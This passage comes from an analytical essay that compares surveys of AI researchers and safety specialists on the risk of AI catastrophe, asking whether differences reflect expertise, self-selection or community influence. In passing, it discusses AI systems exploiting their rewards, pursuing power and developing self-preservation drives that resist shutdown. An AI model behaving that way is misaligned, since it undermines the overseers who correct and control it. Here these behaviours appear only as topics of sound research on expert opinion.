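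Grace and colleagues found no sign of this in 2023. On the direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a median of 10%, while the medians for Europe and North America were both 5%. People who had studied in Asia were also the largest of the three groups in the survey's analysis of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, with 624 respondents, compared with 499 for Europe and 414 for North America.

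A gap of a few percentage points in the share of respondents answering 10% or more could be enough to explain the difference between medians of 10% and 5%, as with the two wordings of the extinction question. When respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in every region. Respondents who had studied in Asia were, if anything, more optimistic on that question than those who had studied in North America. Their median for extremely good outcomes was 15%, compared with 10%, and their median for moderately bad outcomes was 10%, compared with 15%.

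Researchers who studied in Asia seem to have been about as worried as the others, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner. People who expect very capable machines soon may see more danger and more promise in them, which would fit the answers to both questions.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the exposure explanation, in which concern among AI researchers spreads from the safety community. Someone might think there is a 20% chance of seeing equal or greater concern in Asia if that version is true, and a 50% chance if the concern has other causes. If they were 50% confident in the strong version beforehand, the result would lower their confidence to 29%.

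It can't do much more than that, because a first degree is a poor measure of separate training. Many people who study computer science in Beijing or Delhi go on to a doctorate in California or Zurich. All the respondents had published at the same few international venues, where they read one another's papers, and all took the survey a few months after two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. "Asia" also combines countries whose universities and public debates have little in common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, a difference too small to matter much unless the worried ones were especially keen to answer.

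The comparison also concerns ordinary AI researchers, most of whom don't work on catastrophic risk. It suggests that a median of around 5% doesn't depend on growing up near the safety community. That community's influence could still explain much of a safety specialist's estimate of 20% or 30%, because the survey doesn't compare specialists from different regions.

A better test would compare people who studied in China and stayed there with people who studied there and then moved to the West. If the two groups had similar estimates when they graduated and those who moved became more worried, their new surroundings would be a likely cause. The survey would need to be in Chinese, cover people who rarely publish in English, and include a question about where respondents first came across the idea of an AI catastrophe. Low estimates from those who stayed would not by themselves discredit the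 worried, since Chinese universities, companies and officials also influence researchers, who can pick up confidence from colleagues as easily as fear.

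## Whether estimates hold steady across subfields and employers

A researcher who works on face recognition and one who works on Hindi translation may know the same amount about machine learning, but they go to different conferences and have different colleagues. If a general understanding of AI determines people's risk estimates, these two should give similar ones, and so should people with the same depth of knowledge in robotics, learning theory or safety research. Whether a university or a company pays them shouldn't matter either. If selection or exposure matters more, estimates should vary across subfields and employers.

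### Different evidence or different culture

This prediction's weakness is that subfields don't all have the same evidence. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and people who work on it have often watched a system collect the reward without doing the job. Someone who builds software to spot tumours in scans may never have seen that happen. If reinforcement-learning researchers gave higher estimates, they might have learned more from their work. Roboticists might give lower ones because they know how hard it is to make a machine act reliably in the physical world. Equal estimates therefore support the expertise explanation only where the subfields have equal knowledge of the risk. Unequal estimates could come from differences in evidence, or from opinions that people picked up in a workplace or that drew them to it.

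Comparing answers to different questions would help show whether evidence or a general culture of worry explains a gap between subfields, because evidence usually bears on particular questions. Years of watching systems exploit their rewards might make researchers more confident that future systems will pursue badly specified goals, but would tell them little about whether deepfakes will ruin elections. A general culture of worry would raise both estimates. Grace and colleagues have asked questions narrow enough for this comparison. In 2023 they asked respondents how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and only taking actions to attain power had a median estimate below 50%. They also asked how much concern misinformation and ten other scenarios deserved. If reinforcement-learning researchers thought power-seeking more likely than vision researchers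 did, but were no more worried about misinformation, evidence would be the better explanation.

Someone could also share evidence from one subfield with another, for example by showing vision researchers the best examples of systems exploiting their rewards, checking that they understood them, and asking for their estimates again. If the gap between the subfields closed, a difference in evidence probably caused it. If both groups could describe the same examples accurately and still disagreed as much as before, culture or temperament would be a more likely cause.

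Employers offer a cleaner comparison than subfields because a researcher can move from a university to a company and continue the same research. In her first month she learns little new about AI, but her colleagues, her salary and her employer's interests all change. A sudden shift in her estimate of AI risk would point to the company's influence. The exception is a leading AI company, where she may see unreleased systems on her first day.

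### Academia, industry and conference venues

The AI Impacts survey found almost no difference between the risk estimates of respondents in academia and industry. The median in both groups was 5% on the direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 5% for extremely bad outcomes on the five-outcome question. People in industry were slightly more hopeful, with medians of 12.75% for extremely good outcomes and 30% for moderately good ones, compared with 10% and 25% in academia.

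The expertise explanation predicts this result, but two groups with the same median can still differ a good deal. For example, both could have a median of 5% even if 30% of people in one group and 49% in the other answer 10% or more. "Industry" also covers everyone from data scientists at banks to researchers at leading AI companies, who may have less in common with each other than either group has with professors.

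Grace and colleagues also say that authors from the four venues they added in 2023 had similar opinions to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two used before. Their supporting table compares only timelines. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of each milestone are nearly all less than a year apart. The gap is about three months for high-level machine intelligence and about six years for the automation of every occupation. People who agree on when very capable machines will arrive can still disagree about what happens next, so this table can't show whether risk estimates are the same across venues.

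Venues are also a poor stand-in for subfields, because all six publish work from many parts of AI and none specialises in vision, language or robotics. The list also leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics, as a critic noted in Scientific American.

A better breakdown may be possible, because Grace and colleagues asked people which area of AI they had worked in longest. They used the answers to ask how fast that area had progressed, but their paper doesn't break down risk estimates by area. A breakdown made from the public data might not reveal much, because the groups could be small. The question about areas came with one about years of experience, and only 208 of the 1,714 people in the main timeline analysis appear in its breakdown by years. If the same share of the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question named an area, that would be about 330 people, or 33 per area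 if they were divided equally among ten areas. The shares of people giving a risk of at least 5% in two areas would then have to differ by about 24 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

An older survey did find large differences between groups. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would someday exist, and then to answer a five-outcome question like the one in the AI Impacts survey. The worst outcome was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

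| Group | Responses | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" | Median for superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% | 60% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% | 50% |

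The last column gives the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. Artificial general intelligence means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The people at those conferences thought the field should return to that goal.

Müller and Bostrom describe the split as one between "theoretical" groups, who were more worried, and "technical" ones. The "theoretical" label doesn't fit the general-intelligence group, since they report that the vast majority of its members did technical work. This group gave the highest figure of all, so technical work alone can't explain the other two groups' low estimates.

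Different expectations about superintelligence explain part of the gap. If a catastrophe requires superintelligence, dividing each group's risk figure by its figure for superintelligence gives the probability of catastrophe once it arrives, though only roughly, because the calculation mixes means with medians. The result is about 27% for the general-intelligence group and 16% for the most cited authors, a much smaller ratio than the 24% to 8% between their original risk figures. But the philosophy group stands out more after this adjustment, at 30%, compared with 11% for the Greek researchers, who had nearly the same expectations about superintelligence. Many people in the philosophy group were critical of bold claims about AI progress, so enthusiasm for the technology is unlikely to explain their worry. A few extreme answers might explain it, since four people answering 100% would account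 for half of that group's 18% risk figure.

Selection could also explain the difference. The two worried groups had attended conferences that at least one of the surveyors organised or hosted, and they knew who was asking. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't responded and got three more answers, which they compared with the others only on timing.

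Refusals like Dreyfus's probably don't explain the gap between the groups, though. If everyone who didn't respond had put the risk at zero, the philosophy group's mean would fall to about 9% and the general-intelligence group's to 16%, but the most cited authors' to 2% and the Greek group's to less than 1%. The gap would grow in relative terms, because far fewer people in the technical groups responded.

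The response rates do distort the survey's overall mean of 18%. The two worried groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, although they made up little more than a third of the people invited. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the mean to about 12%.

These results count against the simplest version of the prediction, that people who know a lot about AI give similar estimates. They don't show whether evidence or culture caused the differences. The general-intelligence researchers may have thought harder about what would follow human-level AI, or people who already expected AI to have dramatic effects may have chosen those conferences.

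AI researchers disagreed in this way before the safety community existed. Müller and Bostrom mention a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Science fiction could have influenced their answers, but a network of funders and fellowships concerned about AI risk did not yet exist.

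### Surveys that asked something else

Other surveys cover particular parts of the field, but their questions differ. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It analysed answers from 327 people, about 5% of those who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years.

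Grace and colleagues report that 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, with no neutral option. The figure can't be turned into a probability, because someone who puts the chance at 5% might or might not call that plausible.

In the AI Impacts survey from the same summer (2022), 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and a majority gave them at least 5%. Language researchers seem much less worried than other AI researchers if they took "plausible" to mean a chance of at least 1%, and somewhat less worried if they took it to mean at least 10%, but they could easily be more worried if they took it to mean at least 30%. The two surveys also asked about different events. The language researchers were judging a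 less extreme disaster than extinction, since a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors to rebuild. But their statement covered only disasters caused by AI systems' decisions, which excludes a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

Michael and colleagues' sample was biased. They advertised on Twitter and through personal contacts, and 58% of their respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. They also asked about subfields within language research, and at least 20 people marked each one. In a group as small as 20, the true level of agreement could be 20 points above or below the measured one.

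University College London's survey, in which 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, has the opposite problem. It is very large, but the researchers did not ask for a probability or a judgement of plausibility. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 preprint authors in general AI, machine learning, computer vision and computational language, and analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the question about greatest worry. They tested whether worries varied with five respondent characteristics, but subfield was not one of them.

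In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, writing for the same team, says their survey suggests that researchers are not concerned. The survey question does not support so broad a conclusion. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven scenarios separately, and for each one, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. These included a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. Many researchers seem to take such a scenario seriously when asked about it, even though few would name it as their greatest worry.

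The coding of the answers may also hide some concern about catastrophes. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a deadly virus could be counted under malicious use, the most common category at 11%. But some people in that category dismissed existential risk outright. One worried only about how people would use much stupider AI for their own benefit, not about a superintelligence going rogue.

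| Group and date | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language researchers, 2022 | Whether an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2022 | Probability of extremely bad long-run outcomes | 48% gave at least 10% |
| Computer science professors, 2023 | How they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end" | 17% were pessimistic |
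| University College London respondents, 2024 | Their single greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |

The professors' figure comes from a survey of 216 people by the polling company Generation Lab, cited by Grace and colleagues. Comparing subfields requires the same question, asked at about the same time and in the same way. The questions in these surveys differ, so the twelvefold gap in the last column between language researchers and the people in the London survey does not show that language researchers are twelve times as worried. One researcher could, without contradicting herself, agree with the statement about nuclear war, give extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance, feel optimistic overall and name misinformation as her greatest worry. She would count as worried in the first two surveys and as unworried in the other two.

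### Specialists rating their own risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. They chose which of 24 risks they had expertise in and rated the severity of only those. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

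Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. This threshold is far lower than extinction. The experts estimated the chance of such harm within five years, first if governments and organisations carried on as they were and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

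| Risk | Specialists | Mean chance of catastrophe, current practices | With practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The paper warns against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and nobody estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe. It also notes that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave much lower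 estimates for a catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, though the tournament's definition required about 800 times as many deaths.

The paper acknowledges that experts who put themselves forward for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The organisers recruited partly through a public self-nomination form and required members to have experience of work on AI risk or governance, or several publications on it. The panel therefore shows what people in this line of work think, rather than AI researchers in general. It also provides little evidence about employers, because only nine members worked for companies developing the most advanced AI.

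The paper's other main caveat is that experts may be especially worried about their own subject. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a small effect of this kind in an earlier survey of people working on AI safety and governance. Those in policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while those in technical work were more concerned about failures to give AI the right goals. The article estimates the difference from graphs at around 15% versus 10%.

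The Delphi study allows a rough check, because specialists rated the severity of risks in their area, while all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they specialised in them. If specialists exaggerated, risks should tend to rank higher in the specialists' severity ratings than in the whole panel's concerns. Competition between developers fits this pattern, because it tied for the highest severity rating but was not among the panel's five most common concerns. Overreliance on AI shows the opposite pattern, ranking eighth among the panel's concerns and only twentieth in severity, so specialists seem to have been less alarmed about it than their colleagues. The comparison is weak, however, because severity and concern are different things and 41% of the panel counted as specialists in overreliance.

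If every expert rated every risk, researchers could better test whether expertise explains the estimates by comparing each risk's specialists with the rest of the panel. If specialists differ because they know more, they should give higher estimates for some risks and lower estimates for others, since some dangers are worse than they look from outside and others are milder. If people instead specialise in whatever already frightens them, or come to exaggerate it, the specialists' estimates should be higher for nearly every risk.

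With 24 risks, the difference would be easy to see. If specialists were equally likely to be above or below the rest of the panel on each risk, they would be above it on 20 or more about once in 1,300 times. In practice this would happen by chance more often, because the same people specialise in several risks, but it would still be rare. If specialists were below the rest on 20 or more, their low estimates would be just as suspect, because people can grow used to a danger they deal with every day.

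## Whether estimates cluster by community

Clustering means that people in the same community give similar risk estimates even after allowing for what they know. Suppose two researchers have read the same papers and understand them equally well, but only one has friends who work in AI safety. If that researcher puts the risk at 20% and the other puts it at 2%, something other than knowledge probably explains the difference.

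Allowing for knowledge is essential because members of a community often share knowledge as well as opinions. In a fishing port, nearly everyone may believe that a certain sandbank is dangerous because boats have run aground on it and residents hear about it, while people twenty miles inland have never heard of the sandbank. Similarly, estimates could be high inside the safety community simply because people go there to learn about the risk.

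If estimates still clustered by community among equally knowledgeable people, that would count against expertise as the whole explanation. It would not prove selection, since people might have been worried before they joined the community, or the community might have made them worried afterward.

### Comparing people with the same knowledge

The most useful comparison sorts people by both how much they know about the risk and whether they belong to the safety community.

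| | Inside the safety community | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge of the risk | Experienced safety researchers | Security engineers or AI ethics researchers who have studied the case for catastrophe |
| Shallow knowledge of the risk | New members | Most machine-learning researchers and most of the public |

Every explanation predicts high estimates from experienced safety researchers and lower ones from people with neither the knowledge nor ties to the safety community. Most surveys compare only these two groups, so they can't tell the explanations apart. The explanations differ in what they predict for well-informed outsiders and new members of the community.

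| Main cause of high estimates | Well-informed outsiders | New members |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | About as high as safety researchers | About as low as other people with little knowledge |
| Selection | Closer to other outsiders | High from the day they join |
| Exposure | Closer to other outsiders | Low at first, then rising |

Security engineers might be the best outsiders to ask. They know how often a safeguard that looked solid turns out to have a hole in it, and they can judge whether people could contain or switch off a hostile program. Few of them depend on the safety community for jobs or friends. But their work rewards assuming the worst, so a high estimate from a security engineer might come from habit. They would also need to learn how developers train AI systems before they counted as well informed about this risk.

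AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI does to people, such as discrimination by hiring software. Many know the arguments about extinction well because they have publicly criticised them. They are outside the safety community, but they have a community of their own, with its own conferences and view of which problems deserve attention. If they gave low estimates, the influence of that community could explain this as easily as the arguments' failure to convince informed people.

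Any group of well-informed outsiders is also skewed, because people who find the arguments convincing tend to stop being outsiders. Suppose 100 people study the case for catastrophe, 70 are convinced, and 50 of those 70 join the safety community. That leaves 50 outsiders, of whom 20 are convinced and 30 aren't. A survey would find that everyone inside was convinced but only 40% of equally well-informed outsiders were, even though the case had convinced 70% of the people who studied it. To avoid this, researchers would need outsiders who were unlikely to join the community whatever they concluded, such as people twenty years into a career in security engineering.

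New members are easier to find. A survey could question people in the week they joined a university safety group, before they had read or heard much. The nearest available example is the audience at a Harvard University event, though attending an event isn't the same as joining a group. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience is unlikely to have known more about AI than the researchers did, so selection is a better explanation of this gap than expertise. The proper comparison, though, would be with students who knew as much about the subject but didn't attend.

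Measuring knowledge badly can also create the appearance of clustering. Suppose estimates depend only on knowledge, so that people with deep knowledge say 20% and everyone else says 4%. Suppose also that 80 of 100 insiders have deep knowledge, compared with 20 of 100 outsiders. In both communities, a test misclassifies a fifth of the people with deep knowledge and a fifth of those without it. Among the insiders who pass, 64 have deep knowledge and 4 don't, so their average estimate is 19%. Among the outsiders who pass, 16 have deep knowledge and 16 don't, so their average is 12%. The survey would find a gap of seven percentage points between insiders and outsiders with the same test result, even though community had no effect on anyone's estimate.

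### Tools and agents

Field's survey recorded both what people worked on and how well they knew the ideas of safety research, so it comes closer than most to the comparison needed. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people emailed had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students and roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

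Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field wrote the statements after using a language model to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts. The survey did not ask for probabilities, so someone who thought extinction 2% likely and someone who thought it 40% likely could both have strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks.

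Field describes two clusters of beliefs that tended to go together. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner and knew less about safety research. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

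These are clusters of beliefs, not necessarily of people who know one another. Several of the beliefs follow from one another. If a system has no goals, it has no reason to resist being turned off, and if people can always turn it off, a catastrophe is less likely. Two strangers who reasoned clearly from different starting points could end up with these two sets of opinions. A better sign of community influence would be agreement on matters with no logical connection to whether AI is dangerous.

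The average scores by occupation include one such matter, whether some AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
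| Existing methods can produce it | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers scored about a point higher than the other respondents on AI welfare. Whether a machine can suffer has little to do with whether it will kill anyone, so a shared culture seems a more natural explanation for the difference than shared evidence about danger. But Field found little correlation between opinions on AI welfare and the other beliefs across the whole sample. One would expect a stronger correlation if everyone had adopted a whole set of views from one camp or the other.

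The safety group's averages almost certainly come from only seven people. Field gives the group's share as 9.3%, which would be ten people out of 111, but only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey. The shares for the different occupations fit a total of 86, and every one of the safety group's averages is a whole number of sevenths. An average of 1.57 on the first statement then means that the seven scores added up to 11, so at most one person can have agreed with it. Even with so few people, a gap of 1.7 points is hard to attribute to chance, but a gap of one point could easily be half a point or two points among safety researchers generally. The seven also came largely from one fellowship, so they are a poor guide to safety researchers who trained elsewhere.

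### What seven people can do to a correlation

The survey's main evidence about knowledge is that people more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation is weak, at −0.23, and familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05.

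A correlation across the whole sample could come from a steady trend in which each bit of knowledge makes people a little more worried. It could also come from one small group that differs from everyone else in both respects. If p is the share of people in the small group, the group difference alone would produce a correlation of

r = −p(1 − p) × (gap in familiarity) × (gap in agreement) / (spread of familiarity × spread of agreement)

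where each spread is a standard deviation across the whole sample. Suppose the seven safety researchers are 8.1% of the 86 people. The gap in agreement is about 1.7 points and the spread of agreement is 1.19. The other numbers have to be assumptions. Say the safety researchers score 2.5 points higher than the others on the five-step familiarity scale, and that scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group, which makes it 1.38 across the whole sample. Then

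r = −0.075 × 2.5 × 1.7 / (1.38 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

So seven people could account for most of the −0.23 correlation. The correlation among everyone else would need to be only about −0.05 to produce the overall figure. If 111 people answered both questions instead of 86, the seven would produce a correlation of about −0.16, and the correlation among the rest would need to be about −0.09.

This illustration depends on the assumed gap in familiarity. If safety researchers scored only 1.5 points higher, they would produce a correlation of about −0.13. Anyone with the individual answers could avoid these assumptions by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

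Leaving out the safety researchers changes a second result from the survey in a similar way. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their scores added up to only nine. If all seven knew the term, about three of the remaining 13 people who knew it agreed, or 23%. The gap then shrinks from 26 points to 18, and with only 13 people, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

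Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. That would be a strong conclusion even if the correlation were steady across the sample, because people who are already sceptical might avoid the subject. If the correlation depends mainly on seven people from the safety community, it is even weaker evidence about how knowledge affects everyone else, since it then shows only that safety researchers know their own field's terms and take its concerns seriously.

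### Vocabulary as knowledge and as membership

Someone who can explain the "head and shoulders" pattern has probably spent time among people who predict share prices from charts. We learn a lot from this about what the person reads and who they spend time with, but we can't conclude that charts predict prices, or that people who have never heard of the pattern know less about the stock market.

The same question arises for the terms in Field's survey. Knowing what "instrumental convergence" means is real knowledge, because the term names an argument that bears directly on whether advanced AI would be dangerous. But people can know the idea without knowing the name. In the survey, 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop self-preservation drives, while 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. If the same people answered both questions, a vocabulary test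 would count at least 14% of them as ignorant even though they accepted something close to the argument's conclusion.

Familiarity with "coherent extrapolated volition" is a purer marker of community membership than familiarity with instrumental convergence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, proposed in 2004 that an AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Only 8% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. Knowing it gives a person very little information about how likely catastrophe is, since it describes a goal for a future system and gives no reason to think that developers will fail to reach it. If familiarity with this term predicted worry as well as familiarity with instrumental convergence did, membership would be the better explanation, but if instrumental convergence predicted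 worry much better, that would support knowledge as the explanation.

Safety researchers differ from academics by only 0.36 points on the statement about self-preservation drives, compared with 1.70 points on whether the risks are overstated. If they worry because they have learned the argument for instrumental convergence, the gap should be largest on the self-preservation statement. Instead, they share a much lower opinion of people who dismiss the danger, but aren't much more convinced of one of the main reasons for expecting it. The wording may be partly responsible, since the statement said that such drives would emerge "spontaneously", and someone who knows the argument well may think they would arise from planning instead. Seven people are also too few to settle the matter.

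The same caution applies to machine learning vocabulary. Safety researchers scored slightly lower on terms such as "Markov random fields", which describe a way of representing how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. Their lower scores could mean they understand AI less well, but they also partly reflect which courses they took. The term was also unfamiliar to 44% of academics, and many people who build modern language models have never needed it.

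Better questions would test whether respondents understand an idea without naming it. A survey could describe a system that must fetch a cup of coffee, ask whether the system would have any reason to prevent someone from switching it off, and have respondents explain their answer. Respondents who had thought carefully could do well even if they were outside the safety community, and knowing the community's jargon would not be enough.

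### Disagreement inside the safety community

People who work on AI risk should all know roughly the same arguments. If their estimates differed by employer, that would be clustering among people with about equal knowledge. Two small surveys provide some evidence on whether this happens.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group known for its pessimism about AI. Some of the people he asked had recently left OpenAI, and the rest worked at MIRI, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, academic research groups in Oxford and Berkeley, or the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people (38%) answered.

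One question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The other question asked about the same outcome resulting from insufficient technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered more than 95% to both.

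Answers differed widely by employer. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean estimate of 80% on the question about AI systems' behaviour. The mean was 21% for people from OpenAI and 28% for everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. All of these people had easy access to the arguments for catastrophe, and there is no obvious body of evidence that MIRI's staff had and the others lacked. This is probably the clearest sign of clustering in any of the surveys, though it rests on the answers of five people.

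The gap between the estimates doesn't show who was wrong. MIRI may have attracted unusually pessimistic people, or its staff may have persuaded one another. OpenAI may likewise have attracted or produced optimists, so its 21% needs an explanation as much as MIRI's 80% does.

Another team had asked a similar question in August 2020. They contacted 135 safety and governance researchers at a dozen organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 responded. Their answers were much lower than those to Bensinger's question, even though this question covered more kinds of disaster. It counted any existential catastrophe that better development or governance of AI could have prevented, including deliberate misuse.

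| | August 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

MIRI's larger share of respondents explains only part of the difference. Without the five respondents identified as MIRI staff, the mean in Bensinger's survey would still have been about 35%. Some of the 17 respondents who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI, and the mean for those 17 was 45%.

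The form of the questions probably mattered too. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Respondents in 2021 could write any number, and many knew that the person asking was very worried. Bensinger warned that some might have been influenced by this or by the online argument that had prompted the survey. The phrase "drastically less than it could have been" was also vague. One respondent who answered 20% would have given a lower number if it had covered only a destroyed or very bad future, and a higher one if it had meant a wonderful future that could have been far better.

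Worried people may also have been more likely to respond. If all 73 people who didn't respond to Bensinger thought the risk was zero, the mean would fall from 40% to 15%, about the same as the mean among AI researchers in 2023. That is implausible for people at these organisations, so the community's average is very likely higher than that of AI researchers generally. But the two surveys' medians, 10% and 30%, show that the result depends a lot on which safety researchers are asked and how.

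Bensinger had expected more agreement. In 2017 he estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved safety problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 people who fitted that description (58%) did. He noted that the field may have changed in between. The gap between his estimate and the result also resembles what Karger and colleagues found in the tournament, where strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it.

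Pressure to conform can lower estimates inside the safety community as well as raise them. One respondent to the 2020 survey later described feeling uneasy about answering 65% when respected effective altruists would probably say 10%, because a high figure might make the community look strange. This respondent gave the higher figure anyway, but others in the same position may have lowered theirs.

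### Ties to effective altruism in the tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded whether participants had attended an effective altruism meetup, a rough sign of community membership. Since 42% of the experts had attended one, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters, critics suggested that ties to effective altruism explained the gap between the groups' estimates. To test this, one can compare only those who had never attended, about 46 experts and 81 superforecasters. If their medians were still 3% and 0.38%, such ties would explain little of the gap.

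Even without that comparison, it is possible to work out what the critics' explanation requires. Assume that attendance is all that matters, so experts and superforecasters who had attended gave the same range of answers, and so did those who hadn't. Half of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3% or more. If everyone who had attended a meetup gave such an answer, that accounts for 42% of the experts, and about 14% of the others must have done the same to bring the total to half. Applying the same rates to the superforecasters gives

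0.09 × 100% + 0.91 × 14% ≈ 22%

Attendance can explain the whole gap only if at least 22% of superforecasters put the risk at 3% or more. That share would have to be higher if some people who had attended gave lower answers. A count of the superforecasters' individual forecasts would show how many put the risk that high.

This calculation is weak because the 42% refers to all 80 experts, and the share may have been higher among the 32 who specialised in AI. If half of those 32 had attended a meetup, the required share of superforecasters would fall to 9%, which is much easier to meet. Attendance is also a crude measure of belonging to the movement. It counts someone who went to one talk the same as someone who has worked for effective altruist organisations for a decade, and it leaves out a researcher who reads the movement's forum every day but has never been to a meetup.

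In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes an exchange that shows how a community can affect what its members treat as evidence. An expert had based a forecast on a book by Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. A superforecaster replied that Ord was one philosopher with an opinion and asked why anyone should trust it, and the discussion got no further. The expert may have seen Ord as the person who had studied the question most carefully.

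A future survey could measure ties much better by also asking whether people had ever received money from a funder concerned with AI risk, how many of their five closest friends or colleagues worked on it, and where they first came across the argument for catastrophe. The last question is particularly useful because it distinguishes someone who read the argument in a computer science textbook from someone who heard it from a friend at a meetup, even if both now work in the same office.

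### Superforecasters and machine-learning researchers

Superforecasters are also a community, with a forum where they discuss which projects to join next and through which the tournament's organisers recruited them. The equivalent comparison is whether superforecasters who knew a lot about AI gave estimates closer to those of AI experts or to those of other superforecasters. If the well-informed superforecasters gave high estimates, that would suggest the others' low estimates came partly from a lack of knowledge. Equally low estimates would mean either that informed people can reasonably reject the experts' view or that the community's opinion influences its members more than what they learn about AI.

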